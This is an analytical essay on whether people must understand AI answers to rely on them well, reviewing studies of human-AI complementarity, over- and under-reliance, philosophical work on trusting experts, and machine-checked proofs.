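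The comparison with advice also isn't quite fair, because the tree adds a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases. A fairer test might give the user with advice a colleague to consult. How researchers score answers can also affect whether the person or the AI looks stronger. Berger and colleagues also use the colorectal study in the table above, but they count the AI as right in 79 percent of cases, while Campagner and colleagues count it as right in 73 percent, presumably because the two teams scored uncertain diagnoses differently. With the higher figure, the clinicians may have had no advantage over the AI.

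### Choosing by confidence

A rule could choose between the two answers instead of the user, for example by taking the more confident partner's answer. This works badly if the partners misjudge their own reliability, and Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that it can fail even if they judge their reliability perfectly.

Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions and partners whose confidence is calibrated, meaning that when they are 95 percent sure, they are right 95 percent of the time. They prove that any rule for turning the partners' stated probabilities into an answer will in some situations be less accurate than the *worse* partner, unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner.

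Calibration, though, describes each partner separately. Suppose a doctor is 95 percent sure in each of 100 cases and right in 95 of them. The AI disagrees with her in six cases, including all five in which she is wrong. She is perfectly calibrated, but she is right in only one of those six. Someone who went by her confidence in those cases would usually pick the wrong answer, and couldn't learn this from her record alone.

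The theorem has one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated partner who is completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest that one partner could therefore make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes. Beyond that, a rule needs either independent errors or data on how the two partners' errors are correlated. The theorem is about guarantees, so a simple rule might still work well on a particular task.

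Besides the difficult questions described earlier, Xu and colleagues tried such rules on 952 questions about general knowledge, science, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 percent of them correctly, and a majority vote of members of the public was right on 49.9 percent. The researchers used a separate set of questions to calibrate both partners' confidence and to work out when to prefer the human answer. Their best rule was right 69.3 percent of the time. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to rule out luck.

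The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a rule that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached roughly 78 percent accuracy. The rules identified almost none of these questions, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The rules used the AI's answer at least 93 percent of the time.

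On the deception tasks, people were better at spotting manipulation that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical threats. Xu and colleagues also had the AI split questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. This method failed completely on the deception tasks. For example, when given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI wrote sub-questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the other party was being deceptive. Experts might have helped more than these participants did, particularly on the science questions, but a more accurate AI would probably leave fewer questions on which people could help.

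### Gains without discrimination

In the model, a user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has *a* and *b* equal to the same value *c*, and the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{right}) = cq + (1-c)h$$

When a user accepts a random share of an AI's answers, the resulting accuracy is a weighted average of the two partners' accuracies, so it cannot exceed the better partner's. But it exceeds the user's own whenever the AI is more accurate. For example, someone who is right half the time alone, and who accepts a random 60 percent of the answers from an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, ends up right 68 percent of the time. Similarly, Guo, Wu and Yiu show that settling every disagreement with a coin toss yields exactly the average of the two accuracies.

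Even a user who accepts a larger share of the AI's wrong answers than of its right ones can gain from collaboration. If the same person accepted only 20 percent of the AI's right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, the pair would still be right 52 percent of the time. For this user, collaboration beats working alone as long as their acceptance rate for wrong answers is less than four times their rate for right ones.

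The experiments fit this pattern. In all seven clinical studies, including the four without complementarity, final decisions were more accurate than the clinicians' first answers. In Berger and colleagues' data, people with low, middling and high ability all did better with advice. An increase in users' accuracy may therefore show only that the AI is better than they are and that they sometimes follow its advice, so it is no evidence that they can tell when the AI is wrong.

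So Premise 1 is false if "adds accuracy" means improving on what the user could do alone. The argument that users must understand can still hold, because its conclusion compares collaborating with the AI to deferring to it. To beat the better partner, the pair still needs some way to favour the AI's right answers over its wrong ones.

But users can do this without judging the answers. Suppose someone knows half of the topics they ask about perfectly and nothing about the rest, while the AI is right 80 percent of the time on both. If they answered the familiar questions themselves and accepted the AI's answers to the rest, they would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent alone and 80 percent for the AI. Their final answers would match all of the AI's right answers and only half of its wrong ones, so they would meet the premise's condition without examining any of the AI's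 answers. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes that users are equally accurate on every kind of question.

Knowing when an AI tends to fail can serve the same purpose. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera that sets its own exposure. The automatic setting usually works well but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it when they see a snowy landscape. Because they know the camera and can see the scene, they can decide not to trust the setting before they have looked at it.

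## What happens when users cannot check the AI

People who consult an AI system often don't know when it tends to go wrong, and they cannot judge its answers themselves. They may therefore accept a wrong answer or disregard a right one, and researchers have observed both. Newer models are better than most of those tested, so today's users will get wrong answers less often, but how people respond to a wrong answer has probably changed less.

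### Accepting wrong answers

Few people remember the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and hardly any text online mentions it, so a language model trained mostly on online text is likely to make up an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that used six questions of this kind. The AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants with access to it could ask for its answer to each question in the first four experiments and saw the answer automatically in the fifth. All participants could decline to answer.

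The table gives percentages of all questions. For the first two experiments, the researchers reported only how often people declined.

| Experiment | People | Reward for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
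| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped saying that they didn't know. Without a reward, they were right on 9.2 percent of questions, compared with 27.5 percent for people without AI. They were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 on a 0–100 scale in Experiment 2, compared with 29.6 without AI. Since people with access gave fewer right answers in total, they didn't only guess wrongly where they would otherwise have said they didn't know. Some of them must also have given up right answers that they knew or would have reached on their own.

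In the last three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with AI, these payments raised the share of questions they declined by at most about 6 percentage points and the share they got right by 5 to 8 points. They also asked for advice a little less often (4.5 out of six times in Experiment 3, compared with 5.3 without the payments).

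Under this rule, people who are less than 50 percent sure do better to decline. Participants in Experiment 2 who had both the AI and the reward were 73.5 percent sure on average, so it made sense for most of them to answer. But they were too confident, and this was expensive. Based on the averages from Experiment 3, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while people without it lost about half a cent.

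Whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what people can know at the time, and participants had little reason to think this assistant worse than the ones they normally used. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got these questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one. Following the assistant's advice could therefore have been sensible delegation, which Marcoccia and colleagues deny because the advice was usually wrong.

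If the AI's advice is always wrong, a study also cannot measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It can measure how often they accept wrong answers, but not whether they would accept right ones more often. The researchers acknowledge that people might decline advice more or less often if the AI were usually right. If they declined it just as rarely, they would do very well.

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball puzzle. They secretly varied whether the AI was right. People did much better with an accurate AI than with a faulty one, a difference about as large as that between 70 and 30 percent correct (Cohen's *h* of 0.81). Using the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw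 and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

### Passing over right answers

The medical study by Bean and colleagues, who collected their data between August and October 2024, had the opposite result. Users often left out relevant conditions that a chatbot had named, and at most about a third of their final answers included a relevant condition. Participants also chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The chatbots alone chose correctly in 56.3 percent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent.

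A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, just under half of the control group did. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the control group presumably knew no more about medicine. They may have done better because a web page about a condition usually lists its symptoms, which a layperson can compare with the scenario one by one.

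The chatbots were also inconsistent in ways users could not see. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Someone who saw only the wrong reply would have little chance of noticing the error. At least one participant did find a way to test a chatbot without medical training, apparently by withholding some information and then using it to check the conditions the chatbot suggested.

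Novices can gain a lot from AI and still fail to use much of what it offers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology questions to 57 people with little or no experience in the field. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

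The AI often did even better without the novices. On one set of questions, novices with AI scored 25 percent and the AI alone scored 49 percent. On another, the scores were 42 and 61 percent. On a third, both scored 41 percent, while novices without AI scored 10 percent. Novices with AI clearly beat the AI alone on only one set, where they scored 28 percent and the best model scored 21 percent. That result is hard to interpret because a few participants had found questions from this set online.

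Novices like these have little to gain by rejecting an answer. A person who is right 5 percent of the time alone, working with an AI that is right half the time, would have to be 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to beat the AI. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, and they suggest that some of the others relied on it too little.

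The film experiments seem to show that people trust AI too much, and the medical and biology studies that they trust it too little. Part of this difference comes from the researchers' choice of questions. Users who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can still decide how many to accept. Almost any acceptance rate is too high if the AI is nearly always wrong, and too low if it is nearly always right. The same person could therefore appear to trust AI too much in one experiment and too little in another.

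### Students who had and had not solved the problem

Comparing people who have solved a problem with people who have tried and failed can show what difference knowledge makes. Suárez and González (2026) did this with 20 trainee physics teachers in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*. The students first wrote down what they would look for in a classmate's solution, then worked in small groups on the electric field near a charged rod, a problem that requires integral calculus. Eight students solved it at least in part, and twelve did not reach a consistent result. Each student then gave the problem to an AI (GPT-5.4 mini in 17 cases, Gemini 3 Flash in three) and read its solution once. All 20 solutions were correct.

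No student accepted the solution outright. Six of the eight solvers and ten of the twelve non-solvers leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something first, and two students in each group did not accept it. The two groups reached similar verdicts for different reasons. Solvers looked at signs, units and the logic of the procedure, or compared the solution with their own work. Non-solvers mostly got stuck on the mathematics. One said they could not accept the solution because they did not understand the integration steps and so could not know whether the steps were correct.

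These non-solvers noticed that they couldn't tell whether the AI's answer was right, which few people in the film experiments did. The activity made this easier because they had just struggled with the same problem, and the answer sheet let them choose "I would need to check" without penalty. Suárez and González point out that the results don't describe how students use AI when nobody has structured the task for them.

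Since every AI solution was correct, the study cannot show whether the solvers would have caught a mistake. Palod and colleagues' experiment suggests that they might have, because participants who said they knew a solution were much better at telling whether the AI's answer was right. Caution without knowledge is less useful because it protects people from wrong answers by making them hesitate over right ones too.

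### Overestimating one's ability to check

People can withhold judgement at the right moment only if they realise that they cannot check an answer. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage to constrained optimisation. Participants who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the solution it gave was correct and whether they could prove it.

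In the third survey, accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on the easiest problem to 47.8 percent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, about 82 percent of people believed the solution (34.6 points more than were right), and about 69 percent thought they could prove it (13.8 points fewer than believed it). Nobody can prove a wrong answer, so some of these people seem to have overestimated their ability to check.

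However, the evidence for this is weak. Only people who had used ChatGPT answered the questions about belief and proof, so those percentages may not describe the same people as the accuracy figures. The participants were volunteers from one campus, there was no control group, and the surveys did not require anyone to produce a proof. A companion paper on the third survey, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), reports a gap of up to 80.8 points between belief and accuracy. Accuracy was never below 47.8 percent, so the gap cannot exceed 52.2 points, and the two papers must have calculated it differently.

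Larger studies provide better evidence that AI raises people's confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a dinner party or a camping trip. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice from GPT-4 or not. Those who saw the advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

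The extra confidence is sometimes justified. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were more confident than those without, but they were also right more often at the same level of confidence. When novices with AI said they were 100 percent sure, they scored about 45 percent, compared with about 35 percent for novices without AI, so both groups were badly overconfident. In the film experiments, however, confidence rose while accuracy fell. If AI advice makes people more confident even when it is wrong, their confidence is a poor guide to when they should check it.

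### Consultants and teams

Professionals working in their own field should be better placed to check an AI's answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, of whom 373 worked on a business case. They used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. Details in the interviews changed the conclusion, although the spreadsheet seemed complete on its own. The researchers designed the case so that the April 2023 version of GPT-4 would get it wrong even with all the material. Graders who did not know the right answer rated each recommendation's coherence from 1 to 10.

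| Group | Right | Average time | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The paper's summary says that AI users were 19 percent less likely to be right, but the gap was 19 percentage points: 84.5 percent of consultants without AI were right, compared with about 65 percent of those with it. That made AI users 23 percent less likely to be right. Since most consultants without AI solved the case, a large share of those who went wrong with GPT-4 would probably have solved it alone, which means they had the knowledge to reject the AI's conclusion but did not use it.

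The AI also made wrong recommendations look better. By the paper's estimates, a wrong recommendation from someone with GPT-4 scored about 7 for coherence, while right recommendations from people without AI averaged 6. The graders rated the argument, not its truth, so they may not have believed what they read. But a client who sees only the written recommendation and takes a good argument as a sign that the advice is right could easily prefer the wrong advice.

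The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 failed on it, so the result doesn't show how often the model fails. In the other half of the experiment, consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, and GPT-4 improved the rated quality of their work by about 30 percent. The consultants had good reason to use GPT-4 and no obvious sign that the business case was different.

A team might catch more mistakes than one person. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), 81 teams, mostly of students, had to choose the best of four candidates for a job as a pilot. Members had to pool what they knew to find the right one, as in the job-candidate experiments that Levine and Smith describe. Some teams had three people. Others had three people and a chatbot, running on GPT-3.5, that had all the facts. The rest had two people and a chatbot that had only the facts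 a third person would have had, and so recommended a wrong candidate. Participants did not know how much information the chatbot had.

| Team | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| Three people | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Three people and a fully informed chatbot | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Two people and a partly informed chatbot | 8 of 28 (29%) |

These teams followed the fully informed chatbot's recommendation 79 percent of the time, but the partly informed one's only 41 percent of the time. However, rejecting a wrong recommendation did not lead them to the right candidate. In all eight successful teams with a partly informed chatbot, at least one person had preferred the right candidate before the discussion.

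Together, the two people and the chatbot had every fact they needed, but only the chatbot had some of those facts, and nobody else could confirm them. Zercher and colleagues think this made people suspicious. Teams often seemed more surprised by new facts from the chatbot than by those from a person, and they questioned the partly informed chatbot more often and trusted it less. More expertise in choosing pilots would not have helped much, because people could not check whether the chatbot's facts were true.

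Teams did best when they could see all the evidence at once. Of the 22 teams that got the fully informed chatbot to list all the information it had, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the six that did not. Anyone can count the good and bad points on a complete list. But the teams chose whether to ask for the list, so more careful teams may have been more likely to ask.

### Poor questions, fluent text and lack of effort

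People may fail to check an AI's answer for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. They may ask a poor question, trust the answer because it reads well, or not make the effort. An experiment's design can rule out some of these reasons.

| Study | Could users judge the answer themselves? | Who wrote the question to the AI? | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Sometimes | Researchers | For half of the people in three experiments |
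| Bean and colleagues | Rarely | Users | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rarely | Users | None for most |
| Suárez and González | 8 of 20 had solved the problem | Users | None |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | Mostly | Users | Recognition that affects bonuses |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Mostly | Researchers | $10 for the most complete plan |

Poor questions help explain why the chatbots in the medical study named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. But even when a chatbot did name a relevant condition, about half of users left it out of their final answer. A better question would not have helped these users, because a relevant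 condition was already on the screen.

In other studies, the questions seem to have mattered little. Participants in the film experiments could not write their own questions, yet still accepted wrong answers. The physics students' verdicts were unrelated to how specific their prompts were. Consultants given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting did no better than those given only GPT-4, and may have done worse. Poor questions can also result from missing knowledge, since patients may not know which symptoms are important.

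It is harder to say how much fluent text contributes. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel sooner that they know enough to respond. But all of their participants with AI saw fluent answers, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of good prose from the effect of having an answer. Two participants in the medical study seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, with one explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A proper test would keep the answer the same and change only how it sounds. Park and colleagues came close to this with an experiment in which a confident tone made readers report fewer errors.

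The best evidence for lack of effort comes from the event-planning experiments. Colombatto and colleagues removed a key step from each of GPT-4's plans before participants saw them. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to get this advice. Those who took it wrote more detailed plans but tended to leave out the removed step, even though the most complete plan for each event would win $10. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation because most adults know roughly what a dinner party involves, and poor questions are unlikely too because the researchers wrote the prompts. But omissions are hard to spot even for people who are trying, so carelessness may not fully explain the result.

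Rewards also helped in the film experiments. In Experiment 3, a 10-cent reward raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11 to 16 percent, so at least some of them must have known something about the films. People without AI were right 27 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave found something similar with puzzles that most adults could check in a minute. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 people in their third experiment could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. This improved their performance, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. In another experiment with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy, but people relied heavily on the AI with or without the limit.

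Personality may also play a part. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a low need for cognition, meaning they don't much enjoy thinking hard, were more likely to adopt the AI's answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where an advisor argued for right or wrong answers, the same trait was the one most clearly related to being persuaded. Both results fit an explanation based on effort. But Shaw and Nave also found that people who scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were more likely to follow the AI, which suggests that ability matters too.

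The effort a check takes depends on what a person knows. A pharmacist would notice at a glance that an AI had confused azithromycin with clarithromycin, while a patient might need an afternoon of reading to find out. A small reward or a reminder to be careful might be enough to get the pharmacist to check, but not the patient. Regular use of AI could also make checking harder if it weakens the skills that checking requires.

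In the biology study, 83 percent of the novices with AI tried to verify its output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. They had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. But they scored well below the AI alone on several sets of questions, so trying harder probably would not have helped them much unless they also knew more biology.

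## Accepting an answer without understanding it

On several sets of questions in the biology study, novices would have scored higher if they had copied the AI's answers. People also take prescribed medicines and drive across bridges without being able to judge the chemistry or the engineering, and hardly anyone thinks this unreasonable. Anyone who defends Premise 2 (the person who decides must be able to recognise correctness) or Premise 3 (recognising correctness requires understanding) has to explain why AI should be different.

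### Trusting people who know more

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this reliance on others in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose A has good reasons to believe something and B does not. He argued that B can still rationally believe it if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, even if B could not follow them. Hardwig's example is relativity, which he believed although he lacked the mathematics to read the books that support it.

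B's reasons show that A is in a position to know, but they add nothing to the evidence for the belief itself. A chain of people who trust one another must therefore end with someone who has that evidence.

Hardwig also argues that deferring can be more rational than thinking for oneself, because people who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Laypeople may raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether an objection is any good. Hardwig says that patients should not read up on an illness and then diagnose themselves. But he allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who seems to be biased, lying or covering for colleagues, and should normally suspend judgement when the best experts disagree.

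Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took about 50 more. Teams in five regions then searched the data for 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number. If the finding counts as knowledge, either people can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. Premise 2 fails in the first case and holds at most for the group in the second.

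The formula is harder to apply to AI systems, because it isn't clear that they have reasons in the sense that A does. When a chatbot repeats what medical textbooks contain, the user is ultimately trusting the researchers behind the textbooks, but when it produces a new answer, there may be no such person to trust. The user can still have good reasons to think the new answer is probably right, but they will be evidence that the system tends to get such questions right.

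### Evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig makes trust sound blind. Imagine sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Laypeople can often learn things of this sort about experts whose reasons they cannot judge. Goldman considers someone who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence:

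- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people who evaluate experts, including formal qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Arguments can help directly if the listener can judge the premises and see that they support the conclusion. A novice usually can't do this, but arguments can also help indirectly. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, a listener who understands neither may infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into a quick and smooth reply, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce one without knowing more. With AI, smoothness is even weaker evidence, because models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. How well an answer stands up to criticism is a better sign. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants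 who read arguments both for and against an answer were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who saw only the answer.

Agreement is harder to interpret. A guru with a thousand followers who repeat whatever the guru believes provides only one opinion. Goldman makes this precise with probabilities. Let *H* mean that an answer is right, and let *X* and *Y* mean that the first and second adviser give it. Hearing both multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

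$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

The second fraction is what the second adviser adds. It is greater than 1 only if that adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose a user asks two AI models a yes-or-no question, with no idea of the answer beforehand, and each model is right 80 percent of the time. After hearing from the first model, the user should be 80 percent sure. If the models' errors are independent, agreement from the second should raise the user's confidence to 94 percent. But suppose the second model agrees with the first 90 percent of the time when the first is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. The second model is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but its agreement should raise the user's confidence only to 86 percent. If it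 always gives the same answer as the first, the user's confidence should stay at 80 percent.

AI models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. For instance, all three of the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried got the hardest film question wrong. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Disagreement can be more useful, because when two answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

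Qualifications are a less reliable guide to an AI system's abilities than to a person's. A person who has passed a medical exam has usually also learned how to question a patient, so passing is evidence of skills the exam doesn't test. An AI system's abilities can be much more uneven. The chatbots in the medical study did much better when given the full scenario than when they had to get the facts from a participant. A test score is therefore good evidence of how an AI system will perform only when the questions and conditions of use resemble those of the test.

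Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Thirty-eight percent of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies paid for. An AI developer has a similar interest in good results for its own product, so outside tests deserve more weight than the developer's. But knowing about this interest rarely helps people judge a single answer, because the developer usually gains nothing from a mistake about algebra or antibiotics.

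Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best source of evidence about the expert. Novices can check some past answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because an answer that is inaccessible to them at one time can be obvious later. In 2001, only people with special knowledge could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who know nothing about engines can see whether a mechanic's repairs work.

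Track records work well for AI because a user or an independent tester can ask a chatbot several hundred test questions, which nobody can do with a doctor before an appointment. The test has to be fairly long. Sixty correct answers in a row don't firmly rule out an error rate of 5 percent, since a system with that rate would get the same result about one time in twenty. Ruling out an error rate of 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 correct answers in a row. For some questions, people never find out whether the answer was right. A patient who ignores a warning about two medicines and comes to no harm has not learned that the warning was wrong, because most people might escape harm even if it is correct.

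*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that novices who face conflicting experts can reliably reach a better-justified judgement by assessing the experts. This doubt seems reasonable for a juror who hears two expert witnesses and can't investigate either. People who use AI are in a better position if someone has tested the system on questions like theirs.

### What counts as relying well

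Someone who trusts an AI because of its track record will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging whether this was a mistake. Under outcome-graded reliance, people rely well if they accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Under strategy-graded reliance, they rely well if they accept the answer whenever the AI can be expected to do better than they would.

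Fok and Weld prefer the second standard. They imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. A person who is unsure of the answer should go with the AI, but under the outcome-graded standard, doing so is a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. By the same standard, a patient who went to the best doctor in the world made a mistake if the treatment failed.

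Over-reliance, in the sense of accepting a wrong answer, is defined by the outcome of a decision. This makes it a poor way to judge a single decision, but it is useful over many. How often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones shows how well they tell the two apart, which can't be measured by grading only the strategy they used to decide.

The strategy-graded standard also has a difficulty, because expectations depend on what a person knows. The AI's actual accuracy on questions about obscure films was close to zero, so people who took its advice relied on it badly if the standard uses that accuracy, but they may have relied on it well if the standard uses what they could have known from their experience with other chatbots.

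A user who relies only on an AI's overall accuracy has no reason to treat one question differently from another. They will either always accept its answer or never accept it, so they can at best match the more accurate of the user and the AI. To do better, they need information that varies from question to question. One source Fok and Weld suggest is the answer itself, since an AI may be more reliable when it gives one answer than when it gives another.

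Suppose an AI examines 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a disease. It flags 60 scans, 59 of them correctly, and so misses 41 cases. A clinician who knows that the AI rarely raises a false alarm accepts all 60 and reads only the other 940. If the clinician finds 20 of the missed cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 899 healthy scans, total errors fall from 42 to 31. The clinician would make about 60 errors reading all 1,000 scans alone at the same error rates. The clinician must be able to read scans but doesn't need to know why the AI flagged any of them.

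The patient has to decide whether to trust the clinician and the AI together. Ferrario and colleagues apply computational reliabilism, a theory that builds on earlier work by Goldman. It holds that a patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the patient understands it. The evidence for reliability includes past complementarity, whether the process meets medical standards, and whether the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and tells staff when the AI has changed.

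Complementarity, where a human and an AI together outperform either alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never made a mistake, a clinician who always deferred to it would be reliable without improving on it. A pair that outperformed both partners last year may have done so only because of how an older version of the AI behaved, and the current version may behave differently. Ferrario and colleagues therefore give more weight to complementarity that lasts over time and through updates and does not require an unreasonable amount of work.

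A patient who applies this theory has to decide which process to consider. Suppose an AI answers 95 percent of medical questions correctly but only 70 percent of questions about drug interactions. Both figures describe the process behind its warning about simvastatin, but the second is the better guide. Choosing between them takes some knowledge of the subject, though much less than judging the warning itself.

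### Proofs that nobody can survey

Even in mathematics, people have had to take more on trust since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof divided the problem into a very large number of cases. People worked through some 10,000 of these by hand, and a computer did further calculations that nobody could have repeated with pen and paper.

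In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof should be convincing, surveyable and formalisable. Mathematicians can go through a surveyable proof and verify it for themselves, and a formalisable proof can be written in formal logic. The four-colour proof convinced most mathematicians but was not surveyable. In Tymoczko's view it had a gap, which the computer's results filled as an experiment would. He concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly from experience.

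Some of them also relied on testimony. Lipton (2009), a computer scientist, had no first-hand knowledge of the proof but tended to believe it was correct, partly because he knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming.

Surveyable proofs can also be wrong. Almost a century earlier, Alfred Kempe had published a much shorter proof of the same theorem. As Quanta Magazine (2026) explains, Kempe listed six configurations, at least one of which had to appear in any smallest map that needed five colours, and argued that none of them could. Mathematicians could follow his whole argument, but it took 11 years for one of them, Percy Heawood, to find the mistake.

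In the 1990s, Robin Thomas and three colleagues produced a simpler proof of the four-color theorem, though it still needed a computer. Thomas was sure the theorem was true, but he wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that it was "not yet fully understood".

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof. Lean is currently the best known. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, and then a person or an AI writes a proof in the same language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small core program checks whether each one follows from the steps before it by a fixed set of rules. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

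In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) remarks that it is usually much harder to get a proof past a machine than past a knowledgeable mathematician, because the machine check allows no gaps. Kempe's proof would have failed such a check at the faulty step. Paulson adds that some formal proofs are written so that people can read them, while others are not surveyable. Lean's result doesn't depend on whether people can read the proof or on who wrote it. A formal proof is therefore a certificate that a computer can check in full.

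People who accept only proofs that pass Lean's check accept almost no wrong ones, even if they can't follow a single step. They can therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones very well without any of the knowledge that Premise 2 demands. A defender of Premise 2 could object that they have merely replaced one authority with another. But deferring to Lean is different from deferring to the AI that wrote the proof, because people who defer to the AI accept its wrong answers as readily as its right ones.

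People still have to settle two questions when Lean checks a proof. The first is whether the checker is sound. A bug in the core program or an unjustified assumption added as an axiom could let a false proof through. This risk is small because the core is short enough for specialists to examine, other programs can recheck the proof, and Lean can list every axiom the proof uses.

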